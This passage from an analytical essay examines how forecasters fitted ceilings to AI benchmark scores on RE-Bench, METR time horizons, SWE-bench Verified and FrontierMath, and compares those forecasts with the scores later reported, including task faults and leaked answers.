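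A year after that, the curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would be at 1.19, and the curve with a ceiling of 2.25 would be at 1.51. That gap would be easy to see, but on the faster curve AI would already have reached the threshold.

### The date that went into the simulation

The critic then found that the simulation did not directly use the fitted curve. The code drew the date for reaching a score of 1.5 from ranges the forecasters chose by judgement. Lifland and FutureSearch used an 80 percent interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used one from August 2025 to November 2026. Neither interval matched the one on the graph, and both distributions peaked about half a year before the curve's date.

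A table in the RE-Bench section gives these ranges. The critic at first accused the write-up of omitting them and called that a falsehood, but then corrected the charge and apologised. The critic still thought readers would believe that the curve's date had gone into the simulation, and Lifland agreed that the write-up should have been clearer about this.

Lifland still argued that forecasters should be free to adjust the result of a fitted curve in light of other evidence. In the write-up's example, he and Jurkovic expected the curve to be slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record on RE-Bench in the first three months of 2025. Lifland also conceded that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, since its inclusion was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on the length of tasks AI can complete.

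So a wrong ceiling could have affected the dates for a superhuman coder only through the forecasters' judgement. Lifland's interval was wide enough to cover most of the finite waits in the invented series, but Jurkovic's made little allowance for a ceiling close to the threshold.

But replacing the curve with judgement also removed the possibility that AI would never reach 1.5, which had a 2 percent chance under the curve. Both ranges were lognormal distributions, which produce only finite dates, so AI reached 1.5 in every run.

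Other forecasters gave that possibility even less weight. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, opened in June 2025. An early snapshot of 13 forecasters had a median date of 31 March 2027, with the middle half of the forecast between September 2026 and October 2027. The group put only 0.9 percent on dates after 2029, which must include the chance that no AI ever reaches the score.

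### The scores that followed

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the score as 1.13, very close to the median forecast of 1.1 in a survey taken a year earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited another forecast, in which scores reached 1 only in 2027, and had correctly called it too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their colleagues Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen both expected faster progress, and did worse on RE-Bench than on any other survey question.

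Some people in the survey predicted scores that were probably impossible. Epoch AI averaged the estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks, which range from 1.25 to 2.53, and got 1.82. Several forecasts were higher, and Epoch AI suspects from the explanations given that these forecasters hadn't considered a maximum. It calls 1.82 a theoretical maximum, but that may be too strong, because Binksmith and colleagues describe the survey's task ceilings as estimates of what people could score given a week.

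Three of the seven maximum scores are below 1.5, so an AI system can average 1.5 only by scoring well above that on some of the other tasks. It also has to get most of the available improvement on nearly all of them.

The figure of 1.13 measures something slightly different from what Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting, though both cover five of the seven tasks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company left out two tasks because they require internet access. Lifland and Jurkovic had dropped two other tasks, so the two sets have only three in common. Google DeepMind also used a different time budget, taking the best of 16 two-hour attempts on most tasks.

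The ceiling also depends on which tasks are included. Depending on which two tasks are left out, the average of Epoch AI's maximum scores for the other five ranges from 1.54 to 2.03. A threshold of 1.5 is barely reachable if the ceiling is 1.54. The highest average, 2.03, is close to Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate of the ceiling.

Published averages differ even for a single model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 1.04 instead of 1.13. This difference of 0.09 is nearly as large as the whole spread between the seven curves in the invented series. Changing the third score in that series from 1.04 to 1.13 raises the fitted ceiling from 2.25 to 5.1.

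The record may also have been higher than either figure. Epoch AI noted that Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a dataset drawn from METR's test records, offers some evidence on this. It scores each result as a pass or a fail. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 62 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each averaged 35 percent.

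In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on reasoning. That equals the best of eight human runs, although the tasks and time limits weren't the same. In one task, the model cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human reference solution.

These scores rule out the ceiling from the critic's free fit, both as the attainable maximum and as a level at which AI would stall for long. The critic offered that fit as a warning, not a forecast, so the result counts against fitting the ceiling to a few early scores. It also supports Lifland's decision to look beyond the scores, because the human results had already shown that scores above 1 were possible.

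The scores don't show that 2.0 was the right ceiling, because an average of 1.27 would also be expected at some point on the way to a ceiling of 1.4, 1.67 or 2.25. Treating the score as just a lower limit on the ceiling, and ignoring the differences between the task sets, rules out only ceilings below 1.27. The chance of a ceiling below 1.5 then falls from 2.3 to 2.1 percent for the distribution that Lifland and Jurkovic used, and from 25 to 20 percent for one centred on 1.67.

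A score of 1.27 in February was compatible with reaching 1.5 later in 2026. Even a correct forecast of the year wouldn't prove the ceiling correct, because different ceilings can give similar dates. In the invented series, ceilings of 2.0 and 2.25 give dates only about two months apart.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 97 percent on the pass-or-fail scale in the Stanford data, which left almost no room to measure further progress. A pass doesn't record how far a solution exceeds the pass mark, so a model can get close to the top of that scale while its score on METR's original scale can still rise.

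## METR's time horizons: an exponential and a plateau fitted to the same data

METR, which built RE-Bench, also measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, a scale with no maximum. It fits an exponential curve, which has no ceiling, to the results. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-shaped curve to the same estimates and concluded that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025. Their curve levels off at about three and a half hours. By November 2026, the best models were completing tasks that take a person about a week.

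### From task results to a time horizon

An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do.

METR set out the method in its original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. AI systems then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve for each system:

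chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were about five times shorter than 50 percent horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A system with a 50-minute horizon would complete about 80 percent of ten-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

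This curve is also logistic, but it is a function of task length rather than calendar time, and nobody disputes its ceiling of 100 percent. The dispute is about the next step, in which forecasters plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates.

Those horizons are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's o3 an original estimate of 94 minutes, with an interval of 48 to 165. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate is 173 minutes, with an interval of 81 to 411. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the leading models reached in 2025.

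### Why METR fits an exponential

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which is the same as fitting an exponential to the horizon itself. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the line explained at least 96 percent of the variation in the logarithms. A straight line through the raw horizons fitted poorly, as did a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Kwa and colleagues thought curves with more parameters would probably overfit because there were only 12 frontier models.

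*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new estimates, explains why METR doesn't fit a logistic curve over time. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown, and because it had data for only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data could produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, as in the simulated benchmark.

An exponential also involves an assumption about the ceiling, because it amounts to a logistic curve with an infinite one. This assumption hardly matters for a threshold just above the current record, but it matters more for a distant one. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from horizons of about an hour to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and got a central date of mid-2029. Their 80 percent interval, mid-2028 to mid-2030, assumes that the trend won't change. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible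 changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They estimated all three of the curve's parameters, including the ceiling, by minimising the squared errors in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. The curve's mean squared error was 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential.

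The curve's ceiling is twice its value on the inflection date, so that date is enough to estimate the ceiling. METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at a little over 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, so it levels off at a little over 200. A rough refit to METR's published horizons gives a ceiling between 200 and 215 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

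GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already had a time horizon of 173 minutes. The plateau curve leveled off only about 20 percent higher, so it never reached METR's threshold of 167 hours.

### A product of two curves

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason why growth might slow. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering. They suggest that ordinary language models were levelling off by then, and that reasoning kept overall growth going for a while. Their second model multiplies the two contributions:

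horizon = c1 × base(t) × (1 + c2 × reasoning(t))

Both base(t) and reasoning(t) are logistic functions of a model's release date, and only base(t) applies to models without reasoning. The base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024. The reasoning curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2026, which was still in the future when the paper came out.

Because the components are multiplied, several S-curves in a row can look like one long exponential. While one component flattens, another is still growing steeply and raises the product. Growth ends when the last component levels off, unless a new one arrives. The forecast therefore depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and Ge and colleagues say that this can be answered only with knowledge of the field.

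The date for the reasoning curve is based on very little data. At most seven of the 15 models use reasoning, and all of them came out before the estimated inflection point.

The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version, a product of logistic curves with equal growth rates and evenly spaced midpoints. With two curves, the product grows at first at twice the rate of a single curve, then at the single rate, and then stops growing. Growth in this version can therefore only slow down. METR's horizons, however, had sped up. On its original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 109 days for models released since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because reasoning switches on partway through, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

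### What METR had said about plateaus

Ge and colleagues present their result as a correction to METR, which they say fitted a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future, and therefore ruled out a plateau any time soon. METR's appendix on alternative curves contains no such fit and no inflection date. METR writes there that, because the trend showed no sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

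Kwa and colleagues had raised a version of the Pennsylvania hypothesis. They suggested that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time gain from training models to act over many steps, after which growth would slow. They thought a lasting speed-up was more likely but didn't rule out a slowdown.

The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, with its title changed from a question to a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still attributes to METR the view that the inflection point is far in the future, and still places it in the past. It now also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

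### Why the smaller error proves little

The mean squared errors differ widely, at 27.4 and 339.9, but Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair. They computed both errors on the data used for fitting, where an extra parameter nearly always lowers the error, and the sigmoid has three parameters while the exponential has two. They also fitted their curves by different rules, as this table shows. All errors are in squared minutes.

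| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Errors in minutes | 27.4 |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | Success or failure on tasks | 203.7 |
| METR's exponential | Errors in the logarithm | 339.9 |
| Base × reasoning, flexible curves | Success or failure on tasks | 511.8 |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | Success or failure on tasks | 2,874.7 |

Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the quantity in the last column. The product of exponentials in the bottom row turns into METR's curve when its reasoning term is close to zero, so it could have matched or beaten METR's error of 339.9. Its error is eight times larger because it was fitted to a different objective.

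Fitting METR's exponential the same way as the sigmoid, by minimising errors in minutes, removes most of the gap between their errors. A rough refit brings the exponential's error below 100, with a doubling time of between five and six months. The sigmoid still fits better on this measure.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10 percent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon adds about 300 squared minutes to the total squared error, while a 10 percent error on the original GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes adds 0.3. A curve that predicted a horizon of zero for every model up to GPT-4o, a span of more than five years, would add only about 12 squared minutes to the mean squared error.

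In the rough refit, the sigmoid gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, which is more than ten times too short. This miss adds almost nothing to the total error on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it would be one of the worst on the graph. METR's uncertainty intervals widen roughly in proportion to the horizon, which is a good reason to measure errors proportionally too.

The exponential's errors are also the opposite of what a slowdown would produce. More than nine tenths of its squared error comes from the four newest models, and it underestimates all four. For example, it gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 90 minutes, while METR measured 138. So the exponential did badly mainly because growth had become faster than its seven-month doubling time.

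### The slowdown in the 2025 estimates

Someone looking only at the models from o1 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could still reasonably have suspected that growth was slowing, as it does in a sigmoid. The horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every three and a half months. It then rose to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, doubling every eight months.

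Part of that slowdown may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were nearly as easy for AI as tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. If AI ability rose steadily, progress would look fast up to 30 minutes and slower after that. The leading models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024.

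The slowdown also depended on which models were in the dataset. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date of the paper, METR published a time horizon estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, well above the sigmoid's ceiling. With Opus 4.5 as the end point, the doubling time since o3 falls from eight months to four and a half.

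The fit to 15 models gave a ceiling of three and a half hours, but adding Opus 4.5 and refitting by the same rule leaves no useful estimate. In a rough refit, any ceiling from about 500 minutes upwards fits about equally well, and so does an exponential with no ceiling. METR's warning about logistic fits gave reason to expect this.

This supports Ge and colleagues' stated goal of showing how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They called continued exponential growth plausible, said that data alone couldn't rule out either view, and asked for a check against later data. But in the abstract they go further and say that the data does not support exponential growth even over short periods, although their own sigmoid was at least as fragile as the exponential.

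### The horizons that followed

METR revised its task set in January 2026 to include 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. With the new set, its estimates rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 for Opus 4.5. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell, so the measured trend became steeper. The sigmoid was fitted to the old estimates, so the fairest figure to compare it with is Opus 4.5's original 289 minutes. But the interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that estimate alone couldn't rule out a ceiling near 200.

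*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is well above three and a half hours. METR added the model on 20 February, less than two weeks after the Pennsylvania paper.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in May. With it came a notice on METR's page that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

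METR then added much longer tasks and published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than ten times the sigmoid's ceiling.

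The table shows that METR's original exponential also did badly. Its column is calculated from a doubling time of seven months and the published central date of mid-2029 for reaching a 167-hour time horizon.

| Model | Estimated horizon | METR's original exponential | Sigmoid's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
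| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 40 hours | 6 hours | 3.5 hours |

For the first two models, the exponential was even further off than the sigmoid's ceiling. It had the right general shape, but its growth rate was much too low. Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar mistake with more recent data. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March she considered it much too conservative.

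The forecast from the product of two curves held up a little longer, because it predicted steady growth until the middle of 2026. Ge and colleagues say its projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July, when the exponential reaches just under five hours. The reasoning curve is just past its midpoint by then, so further gains in reasoning could at most roughly double the horizon. With a little more growth in the base curve, the ceiling is around ten hours, or slightly more. Opus 4.6's interval includes that figure, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is far above it.

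These results rule out a ceiling of three and a half hours, and very probably one of ten hours. They provide little evidence about whether horizons will level off at a month or a year of human work, because a logistic curve with a ceiling that high would still look like an exponential at 40 hours. They are also consistent with progress coming in waves. Reasoning may have raised horizons further than the fit suggested it would, or another source of progress may have replaced it.

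They also don't show that growth is as fast outside METR's tasks, most of which a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. A plateau could therefore come earlier in everyday research work than on METR's tasks.

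### Predicting a trend's end from its age

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the Pennsylvania paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but objects to assuming that it ends just when someone analyses the data. He points out that United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth in new solar power to stall, but both trends continued.

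Alexander's examples show that people make this mistake, but not how often, because he picked cases in which a predicted slowdown didn't happen. He is also a little unfair to Ge and colleagues when he treats their curve as a prediction of the likely path, because they said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast.

Alexander thinks the best way to forecast the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For people who don't understand the drivers, he proposes a default called Lindy's Law, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so he would expect it to last about seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two.

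The 22 percent follows from assuming that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a trend's life. If the trend is a years old, the chance that it lasts at least another x years is

a / (a + x)

With a = 7 and x = 2, the probability is 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent chance of an earlier end. The seven further years are the median of this distribution. Alexander calls them the average, but the average is infinite.

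The rule's answer depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Alexander says this should be when the trend last changed shape. But METR's horizons sped up around 2024, and a forecaster who counts that as a change gets a very different answer from his.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
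| Start of 2024, faster doubling | 2.4 years | 45% |
| September 2024, o1-preview | 1.7 years | 54% |

The rule also assumes that we observe a trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful. People start writing about a trend when it becomes striking, which may be late in its life. They can also learn from a new AI model or a chip shortage, which the trend's age doesn't reflect. Alexander applies the rule only when forecasters are truly ignorant, and says that AI forecasters know a good deal about things like data centres.

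Alexander's own example of aircraft speed records is close to Ge and colleagues' second model. Each type of engine improved until it reached its limits and a better type replaced it. Eventually nobody had enough reason to build the next one, and the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Both sides agree that the future of such a trend depends on whether something replaces the current technology. When nobody knows, Ge and colleagues' curves assume that nothing will, while Alexander's default is to assume that whatever has kept the trend going will probably continue for a while.

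The date the trend is assumed to have begun matters less when forecasting a close threshold. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about seven months. Under Alexander's rule, the trend has a 93 percent chance of lasting that long if it began in early 2019 and an 82 percent chance if it began in 2024. Reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, would take about 20 months, and the chances fall to 82 and 63 percent. These are the chances of reaching each threshold on schedule, and a slower trend could still reach either one later.

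## SWE-bench Verified: a ceiling lowered by faulty questions

Unlike METR's time horizons, SWE-bench Verified has a maximum score, and faults in many of its 500 programming tasks lower that maximum. Models' scores fell short of forecasts in 2025 and seemed to be levelling off near 80 percent. By July 2026 the best model had scored 97 percent, which is probably more than a model could get without having seen some of the answers.

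### How the tests mark a fix

Each task is a real problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The problems come from 12 public Python projects, whose developers have already fixed them. A model gets the problem report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model's fix has to pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works. If the fix fails any test, the model gets no credit for the task.

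OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes rejected correct fixes. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500.

Some faulty tests got through. One task asks for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests require a function named get_annotation, the name the developers used, but the problem report never mentions that name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. Another task comes from a fix for three problems in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

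### From error rate to ceiling

If a share e of the tasks is unsolvable, a perfect system scores 1 − e, which is the ceiling. The table shows the effect on a threshold of 90 percent, starting from 72 percent, roughly the record at the end of 2024.

| Unsolvable tasks | Ceiling | Share of sound tasks needed to score 90% | Wait from 72% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 91.8% | 10 months |
| 8% | 92% | 97.8% | 17 months |
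| 12% | 88% | more than 100% | never |

The last column uses the waiting-time formula from the simulated benchmark, with a growth rate of 1.76 per year. That rate comes from a curve fitted to 14 scores from October 2024 to July 2026 in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026). The odds of solving a task (the share solved divided by the share failed) grew 5.8-fold a year, which corresponds to a rate of 1.76 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent.

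Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks have errors. In this example, that small difference changes the forecast from a one-year wait at 5 percent to AI never reaching the threshold at 10 percent.

### The AI 2025 survey

In the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, AI Digest asked 421 forecasters to predict how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

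About half of the survey covered five benchmarks. The rest covered AI companies' revenue, public concern about AI, and the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its own models.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 percent, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9 percent. It was the only one of the five benchmarks where the median was too high. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact (for FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7), and the other two were too low. So the respondents' general optimism about AI doesn't explain the miss.

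*AI 2027* made a similar mistake over a shorter period, predicting a rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. It gives the best actual score as 74.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.1, so the record had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount.

### The steep part of the curve

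Some survey respondents expected companies to train their models specifically for the benchmark, and some thought its tasks suited the new reasoning models. Others argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the "steep part of the s-curve". They expected this benchmark to saturate at around 90 percent, so they predicted scores close to that.

Recent scores made a steep rise look likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49 percent in October 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 71.7 percent by the end of the year. The survey's organisers did not update the starting score from 55 to 71.7 percent until several weeks after launch. Some respondents still reasoned from the old figure, which probably pulled the median down.

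But a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90 percent is steepest at 45 percent and is already slowing by 71.7 percent. The climb from 80 to 88 percent takes more than twice as long as the climb from 71.7 to 80. A respondent who expected the benchmark to saturate at 90 percent had good reason to expect slower progress in 2025.

### Errors, hard tasks and chance

Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had stopped scores at about 80 percent. Its estimate of the share of faulty tasks implied a ceiling of 90 to 95 percent, and the models it had tested had solved 87 percent of the tasks between them.

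The 87 percent figure shows that the tests allowed scores above 81 percent. It also makes the median forecast of 88 percent look bold, because one model would have had to solve more tasks in a single run than all of Epoch AI's models had ever solved together. The comparison is rough, since developers often get higher scores from their own models than outside testers do.

Epoch AI also suggested that the shortfall might be due to chance. A score of 81 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so luck on individual tasks is unlikely to explain a gap of seven points. Luck in the timing of releases is a more plausible explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6 percent in April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. The median forecast was therefore about four months too early, a modest error for a forecast made a year ahead.

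Still, several companies' models seemed to have stalled at about the same score. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives results for 88 entries, nearly all of them tested with the same simple tools. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 76.4 percent, and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8 percent. Shared weaknesses or faulty tasks could produce that pattern, but bad luck at one company wouldn't.

Hard tasks explain only part of Claude Opus 4.5's failures. It solved 88 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, but only 40 percent of those that take one to four hours. But the benchmark has few long tasks, and about three quarters of the model's failures were on tasks that take a person less than an hour.

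### Curves that flattened below 80 percent

An analyst on an online forum tried to estimate the share of unsolvable tasks from the scores alone. The analyst fitted two kinds of S-shaped curves, logistic and cumulative normal, to the scores in four rankings and let the ceiling vary. All of the curves flattened below 80 percent, which, taken literally, meant that more than 20 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

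The analyst thought that was clearly too high. More likely, progress had slowed and this had pulled the fitted ceilings down. As in the dispute over RE-Bench, the person who fitted the ceiling had outside reasons to reject it.

The analyst then suggested using the shape of the score curve to measure changes in the speed of progress. The time humans need for the tasks roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons double at a steady pace, scores should follow a cumulative normal curve, which is symmetric. A forecaster could fit that curve to the first part of the rise and check whether later scores fall below it.

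The analyst expected any one benchmark to give a weak signal. Faulty tasks cause another problem, because they also make later scores fall behind the curve.

### OpenAI's audit of the unsolved tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found a much higher error rate than Epoch AI had. The record score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. It selected 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults the engineers reported.

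OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, as in the Pylint task. In 18.8 percent, they checked for something the task didn't mention, as in the SymPy task. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks are presumably solvable, since o3 solved them consistently. If all 82 faulty tasks are impossible, a model working only from the task descriptions could score at most 83.6 percent, below the survey's median forecast of 88.

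Such a low ceiling would also change how we interpret progress in 2025. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the rise from 71.7 to 80.9 percent over a year implies a growth rate of only 0.5, but with a ceiling of 83.6 percent it implies 1.6, close to the rate from Kaliaperumal's fit. Models could have been improving at a fairly normal rate, with scores rising slowly because few solvable tasks were left.

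But models were also failing sound tasks. GPT-5.2 failed 121 tasks in Vals AI's test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, and GPT-5.2 also solved them in Vals AI's test, then 51 of its failures there were on faulty tasks and 70 were on sound ones.

### Leaked answers

Models can solve some faulty tasks because their training data included the original fixes. The tasks come from public code, which many companies use for training. In one task, taken from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the problem report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of Django.

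OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the problem and the fix when given only the task's ID.

A model that hasn't memorized a fix can still look it up if its copy of the code includes the project's later history. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks network access during its tests.

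Leaked answers raise the highest score that a model can reach. If m is the share of faulty tasks that a model passes anyway, the ceiling becomes

(1 − e) + e × m

If e is 16.4 percent and m is 50 percent, for example, the ceiling rises from 83.6 to 91.8 percent. Leaks can also help on sound tasks, so they may inflate even a score below 83.6 percent.

### From 81 to 97 percent

The record stayed near 81 percent until February 2026, then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6 percent in April, and AI Tech Connect's *What the May 2026 board actually says* (2026) then reports 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. On Vals AI's test, Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 97.0 percent. Six other models, from five companies in all, scored at least 95 percent. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the top.

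These scores show that a forecast of scores stopping below 80 percent would have been wrong. A ceiling of 100 percent would have worked better. A logistic curve with that ceiling, drawn through 49 percent in October 2024 and 80.9 percent in November 2025, gives 88 percent for mid-April 2026, which is almost exactly right, and 91 percent for late July, which is six points too low.

The low fitted ceilings look better as estimates of what a model could score without leaked answers. They were a few points below the 83.6 percent that OpenAI's audit implies, while Epoch AI's error estimate implied a ceiling at least six points above that figure. But this closeness may be luck, because the models were still failing many sound tasks when scores flattened.

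Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible, it passed the other 67. Leaked answers probably account for many of those passes, given what OpenAI found in earlier models. Newer models may also be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done, and the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. The published scores don't show how much each of these contributed.

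The source of the extra points doesn't matter for predicting when scores will reach 90 percent, but it does for predicting when AI will match skilled programmers, because a model that remembers a fix hasn't shown that it could have written one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it too.

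### How FrontierMath's ceiling moved

Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath instead of abandoning it. The benchmark's hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, mostly written by mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent.

Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were far too low. When Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about one in 20 needed correction. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems and assumed a rate of 10 percent to be cautious. An audit completed in June 2026 dealt with "small but critical errors" in 42 percent of problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

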